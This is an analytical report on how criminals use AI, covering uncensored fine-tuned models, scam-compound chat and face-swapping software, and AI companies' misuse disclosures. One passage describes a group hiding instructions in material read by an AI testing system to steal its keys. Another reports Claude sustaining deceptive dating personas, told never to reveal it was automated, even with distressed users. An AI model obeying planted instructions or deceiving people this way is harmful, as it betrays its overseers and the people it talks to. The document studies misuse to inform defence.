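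LoRA leaves the big matrix unchanged and trains two thin ones, of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Multiplying the two thin matrices produces a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of corrections, which the computer adds to the original weights. Each thin matrix has 65,536 parameters, so the add-on has 131,072, or about 0.8% as many as the original. The add-on's rank, 16, limits how complicated the corrections can be, because every row of the grid has to be a mixture of the same 16 patterns.

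The computer must still hold the original model in memory, but it needs the extra training numbers only for the add-on. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by compressing the original model during training. As a result, Hughes and colleagues note, hobbyists can adapt models on consumer hardware. At the prices Hugging Face gave in 2025, fine-tuning a model the size of GPT-J would cost less than a month's subscription to WormGPT did.

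Someone who fine-tunes a model with LoRA still needs training examples, which remain the scarce input, and a way to judge the result. The model may imitate the style of its examples convincingly but give wrong answers, and only systematic testing will reveal this.

A small add-on also doesn't turn a weak model into a strong one. In the 2023 tests by Lin and colleagues, FreedomGPT, which used an uncensored open-weight model, answered 90% of requests for malicious code with something in the form of code, almost as often as DarkGPT, which ran on a commercial OpenAI model. But only 21% of FreedomGPT's answers compiled, compared with 65% of DarkGPT's.

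### Who makes uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of uncensored models and has the same lead author as the Malla study. Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so a single machine would have needed about 13 years just to install them all. The researchers instead looked for uncensored models by tracing which models were built from which. A model's page often lists the model it came from and the data its maker used, and a model fine-tuned on harmful examples is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't label it that way.

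The researchers collected 17,104 models that turned up in relevant searches and linked them to the models they were derived from and their training data. They started with 1,218 models whose pages described them as uncensored and 1,218 whose pages described safety training, then used a program to infer the status of the rest from the links and descriptions. The program classified 11,598 as uncensored. When the researchers tested 84 of these with harmful requests, the models answered 69% on average, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models, so the difference between the two groups is one of degree.

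Most of the 11,598 were not new models. The researchers established how people had made nearly all of them, and the groups overlapped slightly.

| How people made the model | Number |
|---|---|
| Compressing an existing uncensored model | 8,647 |
| Training or fine-tuning on uncensored data | 1,620 |
| Merging several models into one | 744 |
| Editing the refusals out of the weights | 548 |

A compressed copy of a model gives roughly the same answers as the original but needs less memory. Making one requires a standard tool but no training, so about three quarters of the total is evidence of people repackaging each other's work.

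Even people who trained models relied heavily on other people's work. Of the 562 trained or fine-tuned models whose pages named a technique, 492 used LoRA or QLoRA, and only 39 changed every weight. Makers listed 719 training datasets, 98% of which were also on Hugging Face. A fraudster who wanted a chatbot without refusals would have little reason to train one from scratch.

The list also includes models that nobody had to uncensor. One is GPT-J as EleutherAI released it, so the makers of WormGPT probably had no refusals to remove. The three most downloaded models are ordinary releases from Mistral AI and account for about a quarter of all downloads in the study.

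Adult role-play is a far more common purpose than crime. The researchers found 3,446 models whose descriptions mentioned erotic or other adult role-play and 413 whose descriptions mentioned offensive cybersecurity. They also identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, 37 of which offered adult role-play and 10 of which offered help with hacking or malicious code. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, listed its models as "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", but discussions among its users showed that both were free downloads.

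There was much less on the criminal forums. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models among 16,106 on three forums. Twenty advertised products. In the other 12, experienced members recommended models and explained how to set up a free alternative to services such as WormGPT. This is good evidence that some forum members can reach rung three, although they were telling newcomers to download a model rather than train one.

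More recent counts are larger. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) found 6,644 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with publisher labels such as "uncensored". These models had been downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. According to SecureWorld, people were publishing such models about three times as fast in the second quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025. ThreatDown sees the figures as a sign that malicious AI is moving offline, where nobody can monitor it.

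The figures don't show this, because they contain no information about who downloaded the models. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* points out that they don't show how many people did, either. One person may try several compressed versions of the same model, and an automated system may fetch the same file many times. If the mix of purposes is still similar to that of 2025, most downloaders probably want adult role-play or a chatbot that doesn't lecture them. Some could be criminals, but 22 million is not an estimate of how many.

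### Whether criminals fine-tune chatbots themselves

There is little evidence that sellers of criminal chatbots have fine-tuned any models. It consists mainly of the WormGPT creator's claim, Simonovich's inference about the Mixtral version, and Ciancaglini and Sancho's description of Xanthorox as a fine-tuned Gemini. The last deserves the most weight because Ciancaglini and Sancho had studied the product in detail. But a customer of Xanthorox sees only its answers, and it is hard to tell from those whether the model was fine-tuned or just given a good system prompt.

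An investigator who had the weights could learn much more by subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect model's. The difference would show whether anyone had changed them. A LoRA add-on would leave a recognisable trace, because its changes to the weights are mixtures of a few patterns. The investigator would then have to check whether the same add-on was already on Hugging Face. The weights would suggest that the group had done the training only if the add-on wasn't there, and training files or messages would still be better proof.

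Flashpoint, which argues that criminals already run customised models privately, reports that "cybercrime-trained" tools were widely available in the first half of 2026. But it describes what criminals can run as "illicitly-trained models or jailbroken variants", which covers two levels of capability. A criminal who downloads a hobbyist's uncensored model fits that description without having trained anything.

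A small supplier can fine-tune a model. Lin and colleagues found two businesses that had built specialised uncensored models and published them openly, WhiteRabbitNeo for hacking and DreamGen for adult stories. Prosecutors have also brought cases that involve fine-tuned image models. Sellers of criminal chatbots could probably do the same, but they have little commercial reason to, because their customers can't tell whether they did. A group that fine-tuned a model for its own use would not show up in these investigations or on a forum.

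## Software used in scam compounds

The syndicates behind scam compounds could afford to hire engineers. Investigators have examined some of the software used by workers in the compounds. Its makers sold it on Telegram for cryptocurrency and, as far as anyone could tell, had based it on models that other people built.

Some workers get no special software, which puts them on rung one of the capability ladder. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former captive named Okindo describes a large room in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, where he worked with hundreds of other forced labourers. Many of them used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans about bogus cryptocurrency investments. This kind of fraud, in which the scammer spends weeks winning someone's trust before taking their money, is called pig-butchering.

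### Inside the chat software

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates criminal networks, worked with the Associated Press to find out what software better-equipped scam workers use. They interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, who led them to two sets of tools, KT Smart Translation and a 13-product suite from a business called 007TG. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines KT and two products from the suite, SCRM Champion and CloudSeven.

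According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026), traffickers at Tai Chang, another compound in Myanmar, forced an Indian man named Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to use KT. Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) reports that he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. At about 1,700 people a day, most probably received little more than an opening message.

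KT combines 14 social media and messaging platforms in one program. It translates conversations using Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and South Korea's Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. A worker can write to people whose language he doesn't know, and a Chinese-speaking supervisor can read the conversation afterwards.

KT also includes four chatbots, one of which is for role-play. A worker pretending to be an engineer, for example, can give it information about engineering, and it will suggest replies that sound like an engineer's. The bot retains what users tell it. Software usually does this by saving the text and adding it to later requests, not by training the model.

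Di Girolamo identified the role-play model as OpenAI's GPT-4 by asking the bot. This is fairly weak evidence, but it doesn't matter much for the question of skill, because if the answer was wrong, the bot was most likely running on another company's model.

SCRM Champion works across 15 platforms and resembles the software that sales teams use to track customers. It suggests replies, records who has contacted whom, and lets one scammer pass a victim to another. Its makers also advertised sentiment analysis, which uses a model to estimate from messages how the other person's mood is changing. A manager could use this to see which workers are winning people over. The program connects to OpenAI's models and to Dify, a platform for building language model applications with less programming.

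CloudSeven is employee-monitoring software. It takes screenshots of workers' computers at random times, records their hours and, according to its makers, uses AI to write reports on their behaviour. Its code can connect to more than 20 models and providers, including OpenAI, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. For each one, it converts requests into the provider's format and converts the answers back. This is useful but ordinary programming, and free libraries do the same job.

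According to the report's summary, these 20 models produce the reports on employees. The analysis doesn't support this, because a separate file handles the monitoring and Di Girolamo couldn't determine which models that file uses, if any. A connection in the code also doesn't show that anyone has used it. The number of models is uncertain too, because some names on the list, such as Azure and Fireworks, are services that host models.

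Di Girolamo could see only the front end of KT and CloudSeven, the part that runs on the customer's computer. Both use Electron, a free framework that packs the front end into a single file, and he extracted the code from that file. He could not see the suppliers' servers, where a supplier could run its own model. The customer's copy would then contain only an address to send requests to. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, so he relied on the connections its makers listed in their help pages, where they didn't name the OpenAI models it used.

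This is good evidence of what the programs can connect to, but it can't rule out that they also use a home-made model. Still, the outside services would explain nearly everything Di Girolamo describes, so both suppliers belong on rung two until someone finds evidence of greater capability.

OpenAI banned three accounts for supporting online scams after the Associated Press gave it information, but a ban like that would only inconvenience the supplier, because CloudSeven's users could switch to models from 19 other providers.

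The suppliers marketed SCRM Champion and CloudSeven to Chinese businesses that want to sell abroad, and Alibaba Cloud listed both products on its marketplace. Some customers may well have been lawful. But *Incident 1589* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reports that payment records link 007TG to at least four known scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. Nobody knows how much of that money the networks would have earned without 007TG.

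### How live face-swapping works

When a victim asks for a video call, a scammer who has been posing as a young woman needs more than chat software. Live face-swapping software can give the scammer her face by altering every frame of the video before it leaves the computer. At 30 frames a second, the software has about 33 milliseconds to alter each frame.

First, a small model finds the performer's face and marks points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The software uses these points to cut out the face and turn it to a standard position. A second model, the encoder, reduces the cropped picture to numbers that represent the expression, the angle of the head and the lighting.

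A face-recognition model captures the other person's identity by converting a photograph of them into a list of numbers, often 512, that stays much the same whether they are smiling or frowning. The swapping model combines this list with the numbers that describe the performer's expression, and draws a new face with that expression and the other person's features.

The software then blends the new face into the original frame. It has to match the colour of the skin and select which pixels to replace, so that hair or a passing hand stays in front of the face. Finally, it sends the video to WhatsApp or Zoom as if it came from an ordinary webcam.

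How much skill this takes depends on the software's design. With older software, someone usually had to train a model for each face, which took thousands of pictures and many hours of computing. With newer software, a developer trains one model on very many faces, and it can imitate a new person from a single photograph without further training. A fraudster who downloads and runs a newer model is on rung three, however convincing the result looks.

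Most of these programs replace only the middle of the face. The head shape, hair and body are still the performer's, so the result is most convincing when the two people look somewhat alike. Spread fingers in front of the face are also difficult, because the software has to separate them from the face along many narrow edges in every frame.

### Haotian AI

Haotian AI is the best-documented face-swapping product for scammers. Its Chinese-speaking sellers advertise it in Telegram channels aimed at the bosses of pig-butchering operations. In one advertisement, according to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, they asked how such a beautiful girl could lie.

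For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* (May 2026), a reporter bought a copy of the real-time deepfake software. It cost $1,998 a year, plus $498 for each custom face, and ran on a good gaming computer. A technician remotely took control of the computer, which was at a security company that had agreed to host the test, and had everything working within minutes. ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese anti-fraud group whose founder was one of the report's sources, published a translation titled *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026).

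The sellers charged $498 for a custom face, which they made from three to eight photographs and had ready the same day. That is far too few photographs for the older design, but it fits the newer one, in which the software only needs a very short calculation to get an identity from them. The sellers called the custom face a "model", which suggests training, and they may also have done some fine-tuning.

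The first trial failed. Tom Cross, the head of threat research at GetReal Security, sat in a dim hotel room, and the reporter's face looked stretched over his, partly because the two men are built differently. The results were much better for a colleague of Cross whose face was closer to the reporter's, even on a Starbucks's public Wi-Fi. He could pinch his cheek and cover his nose without disrupting the face swap. Performers in Haotian's promotional clips pass a hand across the face without trouble, but in the test the picture warped as soon as the fingers spread.

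Cross also examined the program's files and found several popular AI libraries, including inswapper, a face-swapping model that the company InsightFace had released for research. 404 Media concluded that Haotian probably repackaged open-source tools. This is code-level evidence for rung three, stronger than anything investigators have on most criminal chatbots, but it doesn't show whether Haotian's developers improved the model.

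The software also fooled at least one detector, a model called Xception. Charles Fross, a co-author of a study published in June 2025, told the reporter that Xception classified 89.1% of the ordinary test samples correctly but labeled almost all of Haotian's as genuine. Detectors learn the flaws of the fakes in their training data and often miss fakes from a program they haven't seen, so Haotian's developers may have fooled Xception without trying to. They have since advertised a product for defeating identity checks, which is a different problem from fooling a person on a call.

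Customers seem to be paying mainly for setup and support. Anyone with a suitable computer can download a free face-swapping program, but many skilled scammers can't install one. Haotian sets it up for them, opens a Telegram group for each customer, and explains how to use it with each calling app. ChongLuaDao gave the reporter screenshots in which Haotian offered to send somebody to install it in parts of Cambodia.

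Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that Haotian's wallets had received more than $4 million since October 2023. That is about 140 times the amount Lin and colleagues traced to the original WormGPT. At the 2026 prices, that sum would pay for about 1,600 one-year licences with one custom face each.

These figures don't show how much of the scam industry uses Haotian. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) says that most pig-butchering operations use it for their video calls, but offers no evidence. A compound could share one licence among many workers or use a competitor's product. The reporter found three similar products, one at about the same price. Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* describes other face-changing tools on a large criminal marketplace, including one whose sellers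 recommended advanced consumer graphics cards. New sellers can build on free models, so they need to develop little themselves.

### The people called "AI models"

Face-swapping software still needs a person in front of the camera. Compounds recruit people for this and call them "AI models". Chat operators exchange messages with the victims, and when a victim wants to see the person he has been writing to, the operator hands over to one of these performers. The software changes the performer's face to match the photographs the victim has already seen.

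Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, which found job advertisements mentioning around 100 video calls a day. A 12-hour shift would leave about seven minutes for each call. Researchers at Humanity Research Consultancy, a group that studies trafficking, found a pitch from a 24-year-old Uzbekistani who called herself Angel. She said she spoke four languages and had a year's experience, and she wanted $7,000 a month.

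Angel asked for $84,000 a year, about 34 times the price of a Haotian licence with one custom face. We don't know whether anyone paid her that much, but if compounds pay even a fraction of it, the software costs them less than the performer. They still need a person who can flirt, improvise and notice when the victim gets suspicious. The software also works better when the performer resembles the invented person.

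Not all of these models are free to leave. A former captive told WIRED that it was hard to know who was working voluntarily, because the bosses beat and sexually harassed the models too. The advertised salaries are therefore an unreliable guide to what compounds spend on them.

Scam compounds may not always need performers. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that scams might soon require no human scammers. Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, also expects compounds to need fewer ordinary workers, but said in Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* that he hadn't yet seen a reduction in trafficking. The job advertisements also suggest that compounds still needed people in early 2026, since criminals who could automate a persuasive video call would have little reason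 to recruit people to make 100 a day.

### Who employs the engineers

Because of that job title, searching compounds' recruitment advertisements for "AI" would return many results unrelated to engineering. Many of the other jobs are for people who write messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs, with flights, meals and visas included.

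The clearest evidence about engineers is a job post from 2024, in which someone apparently connected to the supplier 007TG used a public freelancing site to look for an engineer to build SCRM Champion. The poster wanted the program to translate text and audio using services such as ChatGPT, Google, DeepL and China's iFlytek. It also had to translate messages back into the original language, presumably so that someone could check them, and show whether a colleague had already contacted the same target.

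None of the work Di Girolamo describes in the posting involves training a model. A competent programmer could do it by connecting existing services, and the hard part would probably be keeping 15 platforms working in one program. 007TG had been in business since 2017 but still looked for a freelancer to build one of its main products. It may have had engineers who were busy with other work, but a company with its own machine-learning team would hardly need a freelancer to connect its software to ChatGPT.

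007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a marketing company in Singapore. HiSeven was still recruiting in Hong Kong in September 2025, and its advertisements emphasised commercial applications of AI. That could mean anything from selling chatbots to building them, so the advertisements don't justify rating the company's technical ability any higher.

Evidence from inside the compounds is much thinner. ChongLuaDao told 404 Media that compounds use free face-swapping software, tools from outside contractors and programs they developed internally. The internal programs would count as in-house capability, but ChongLuaDao named no compound and described no such program. "Developed internally" could also mean that an employee added a new interface to a free model. This is an observer's report, and it supports rung three at most.

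Jetton also predicted that a more automated scam centre would still need "some engineers to get started". He didn't say what the engineers would do. They could be setting up computers, connecting chat software and replacing banned accounts, none of which requires knowing how to train a model.

None of these investigators identifies a compound that employs machine-learning staff. The Associated Press had tens of thousands of leaked files and interviewed three dozen current and former scammers, so its reporters had a fair chance of hearing about such staff, but a much better chance of hearing about chat operators. A trafficked worker who escapes can describe the program he used, but he may never have met the person who chose it. A well-paid engineer has less reason to escape or to talk to a journalist. Payroll records, training data or code from a seized server would be much better evidence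 of whether compounds employ such staff.

Most of the skill that investigators have documented so far belongs to the suppliers, who integrate existing models into their products. 007TG, KT and Haotian took models built by OpenAI, Google and InsightFace and made them usable for someone with a hundred conversations open and no technical training. This takes competence, and a compound that tried to do it alone might find it harder than it expected.

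A syndicate can also replace this kind of skill fairly easily. 007TG closed in December 2025, saying that hackers had disabled its servers, though the real reason is unclear. Afterwards, Di Girolamo found web pages for 007TG and SCRM Champion that sent visitors to a different product, Haiwang SCRM. Chinese authorities had already seized Haiwang SCRM's website, but a compound that wanted similar software could have hired another freelancer.

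## What AI companies find in their own records

Di Girolamo could read the scam software on a customer's computer, but not the requests that the suppliers' servers sent on to OpenAI and other model companies. The model companies have those requests. When they ban someone for fraud or hacking, they sometimes publish a misuse disclosure, which is an account of what that person did. OpenAI began doing this in February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks by the time it released *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). These networks include propagandists and spies as well as criminals.

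### How a misuse disclosure is made

Anthropic finds suspicious accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). The safeguards include classifiers, programs that sort conversations by how dangerous they look. Some cases start with a tip instead, as when OpenAI began investigating a scam network in the Cambodian city of Poipet after a lead from WhatsApp.

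A single request seldom reveals fraud, because translating a message or building a website may be innocent or criminal, depending on who wants it. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns across many conversations. They also have to work out which accounts belong together, because large operations use many. Accounts that send traffic through the same server or reuse the same long instructions probably have the same owner.

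The investigators then try to identify that owner. They look at the language of the requests, when the accounts are active, and what users reveal about themselves. One user in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The companies rarely publish names. Anthropic gives each group a number that starts with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

An AI company that finds misuse in its records closes the accounts involved, usually passes its findings to other companies and the authorities, and chooses a few cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It has four pages on scams, compared with 37 on cyber operations and 40 on influence operations.

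The published cases are also a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. If that is roughly right, scammers use ChatGPT for scams at least several hundred thousand times a month.

A company's logs are among the better kinds of evidence, but readers see only the company's summary of them. Readers can check some details, such as the web addresses that Anthropic publishes so that other companies can block them, but not what the criminals typed. The company itself sees only what happens in the conversation, so it rarely knows how much money anyone lost.

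### GTG-15001, the dating-app studio

The most detailed fraud case in the September report is GTG-15001, an app studio in China. It used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

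The apps made money from conversation. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and customers bought coins to refill it. The studio therefore only had to keep people talking, whereas a pig-butchering gang has to persuade people to make a large investment.

Each persona led the customer through a fixed series of conversational stages. The studio instructed Claude to deflect requests for photos or video calls and never to disclose that the persona was automated. Other parts of the software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked customers who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

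The studio also recruited real people and mixed them into the same feed, with about three AI personas for each real person. These workers made the live video calls and followed customers on social media, which helped convince doubters. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. If the worker did this in time, the software held back the reply that Claude would have sent.

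Most of the business fits on rung two of the capability ladder, building software on someone else's model.

| Part of the business | What did the work | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the apps' code | Claude, as a coding assistant | One |
| Running the personas | Claude, connected to the studio's own software | Two |
| Suggesting replies, scoring the attractiveness of faces, checking photos and voices | A small model from another company | Two, or three if the studio ran it |
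| Making profile pictures | An image-editing model from another company | Two, or three if the studio ran it |
| Video calls and social media follows | Real people | None |

Anthropic doesn't say where the two smaller models ran. It shared its findings with the models' developers, who could act on them most easily if the studio was using their servers. That makes rung two more likely for both models.

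The studio was a competent software business with employees, a payment system, and code that hid parts of its apps from Apple's and Google's app store reviewers. But nothing Anthropic describes required anyone to train a model, and the company says the studio used no new misuse technique.

The studio's apps produced more than two million messages in a fortnight, along with information about which conversations kept customers paying. The studio could perhaps have used these to fine-tune an open-weight model that no company could take away. Anthropic reports no sign that the studio did this. Presumably Claude already met its needs.

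The studio hardly needed a jailbreak either. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including a few in which a customer disclosed a serious illness or acute distress and the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm. Hughes and colleagues found that guardrails hold back low-skilled criminals. But guardrails that examine one conversation at a time are of little use when the crime is deceiving customers about the service.

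### OpenAI's cases from Cambodia

OpenAI's disclosures about scam compounds describe simpler work. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation, and OpenAI concluded that the networks were adding AI to their existing methods. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

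Two networks used tricks that put them on rung one. One of the Cambodian networks invited Americans to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen people seemed to be discussing their investments. The scammers had written the whole discussion in Chinese and translated it in one block. Another network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network, which the company calls "Date Bait", that advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men who liked golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's API and posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted and sent him to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT gradually took over. They pressed him to pay for a series of "missions"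 and finally demanded a large sum that they called the "kill".

Using a chatbot puts this work on rung two, but the scammers also asked ChatGPT how to connect their software to OpenAI's API. This suggests that nobody in the network had much experience of working with models. It doesn't prove that the network had no programmer, because professional programmers ask chatbots for this sort of help too. The network tracked the performance of departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". None of these is an engineering team, but a list of sales teams might not include engineers.

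The same disclosure describes "False Witness", a scam operation, also very likely in Cambodia, that offered to recover money for people who had already been defrauded. It invented at least six law firms and impersonated the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. The scammers had ChatGPT make fake bar membership cards for their invented lawyers, but they mostly used it to translate messages or make them sound like an American attorney's.

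The Poipet network, which OpenAI described in July 2026, combined investment, romance and gambling scams with threats from fake police officers. Its members used ChatGPT to forge passports and legal notices. They also kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations referred to escape attempts. The network was large, but nothing OpenAI describes was above rung one.

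For both Date Bait and the Poipet network, OpenAI's figure of hundreds of targets comes from the scammers' own messages. Workers may exaggerate their results to a supervisor, and OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. OpenAI has much firmer evidence of what the scammers asked ChatGPT to do, because it has the requests themselves.

### Data thieves who work with agents

Anthropic's hacking cases involve more technical skill than its fraud case. The company banned several groups that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. The groups used different tools but worked in much the same way.

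One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that the developers had left in the code. The same person built an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the cardholders' addresses. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, that affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations. These tokens let a program into an account without a password. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work.

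The company thinks such operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave Claude a general goal, and it examined the system, wrote programs, ran them and tried again. The French-speaking affiliate's skills were uneven, since he or she could process 1.8 million apps but left one server's address exposed.

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking group that attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. It also relayed victims' identity checks to capture verified accounts. The group later targeted AI companies. It hid instructions in material that one company's automated testing system processed, and so obtained the system's access keys for several model providers.

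GTG-50020 then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to use a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

These groups built software around Claude, or adapted free attack software that already worked with language models, which puts them on rung two. Searching millions of apps and tricking a testing system take skill in hacking and programming rather than machine learning. Anthropic doesn't describe any of these criminals training a model.

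### The trade in stolen AI access

GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates both used keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. A thief can sell a stolen key to a reseller, or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political activist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European parties entirely on stolen keys.

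Many owners publish their keys by accident, in apps, websites or public code. Criminals also steal them in bulk. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how the group TeamPCP planted password-stealing code in several popular software projects in March. One of them was LiteLLM, which connects programs to many AI providers and therefore handles their keys. TeamPCP made money from the stolen passwords by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups.

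GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, cheated buyers of what it called discounted access to Claude. It secretly sent their requests to a different model, stole their real Anthropic logins, and sold those to other resellers. Like the buyers of criminal chatbots, these customers had no easy way to tell which model they were using.

The trade in stolen keys doesn't show that the thieves can't run models themselves. A stolen key gives free access to a better model than they could download, so even a group that could run an open-weight model might steal keys. GTG-50020's campaign is slightly stronger evidence of limited capability. The group attacked 30 companies to reach one unreleased model, so it evidently has nothing as good, but a gang wouldn't be expected to match Anthropic. The group's members might still be able to run or fine-tune a smaller model.

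Anthropic's records include only criminals who used Claude. The company can therefore show that some capable thieves depend on commercial models, but it can't show what share of thieves do.

Stolen access also makes a ban less effective. When a company cancels a stolen key, the thief and the customer who owned it both lose it, but the thief may have others. Resellers continually replace the keys that stop working. A group that depends completely on commercial models can therefore keep using them after losing any one account.

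The same disclosures describe people copying Claude on a huge scale by training new models on its answers. Anthropic attributes this to commercial laboratories in China, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and not to crime groups. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also reports this.

### An exploit for an unknown flaw

In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Several prominent cybercrime groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. The exploit got past the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular program for managing computers over the web, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google told the software's maker about the flaw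 and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

Google didn't have the conversation in which a model supposedly helped write the exploit, so it inferred the model's role from the code. The code contained textbook-style explanations, neat help menus and an invented severity score. Criminals rarely document their own tools this way, so this is good evidence that a model wrote much of the script.

It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the program. Google argues that the type of flaw also suggests a model found it. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Language models are good at noticing such contradictions, while ordinary scanning tools tend to miss them. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but human experts find flaws like this too.

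Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, its own model, and doesn't identify another. They may have used a commercial chatbot (rung one) or an open-weight model on their own computer (rung three). The exploit alone doesn't show which, because both would produce similar code.

Anthropic has more direct evidence from GTG-50029. The activist used Claude to develop and test an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites with it. Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible account on the forums of anyone finding a new vulnerability with a language model. These two cases show that it is no longer safe to assume attackers can't do this, even if forum members still don't talk about it.

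### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. A set this large helps show what most banned users do, which individual cases can't.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation, and those on 560 accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware. Users on only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. This suggests that most people were asking for code and running the attack themselves, which fits the forum evidence fairly well.

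The proportion of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The proportion would go up if investigators got better at recognising serious attackers, even if the attackers hadn't changed.

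Anthropic's risk score adds up three things: how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted. A more capable model contributes more, so the score can rise even if users are no more skilled than before. Guru and colleagues found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, which would mean that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation.

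The techniques changed less than the risk ratings. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Requests to develop tools fell by 12%, while requests to explore the accounts on a network, which usually come from attackers already inside it, rose by 8.9%. Activity shifted somewhat from preparation to live attacks, but these figures suggest a smaller shift than the jump from 33% to 56% does.

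Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify, so they are not a random sample either and probably over-represent people who used Claude heavily. They include at least one state-sponsored spy, and a person with several accounts may be counted more than once. The accounts are also weak evidence of machine-learning skill, because the catalogue describes ways of attacking computers. Four fifths of the users worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which someone on rung one can use.

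### Whether AI has closed the skill gap

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Google drew a similar conclusion the same month, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). Hughes and colleagues, however, found no evidence of major structural disruption on the forums. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the researchers looking at different times.

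Hughes and colleagues' conclusion holds through the end of 2025, and Anthropic's cases begin that December. For the period before December, company records and forum posts mostly agree. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking criminal who used several accounts to build malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the criminal any ability that wasn't available elsewhere. In the first half of the 832-account study, most users were low risk.

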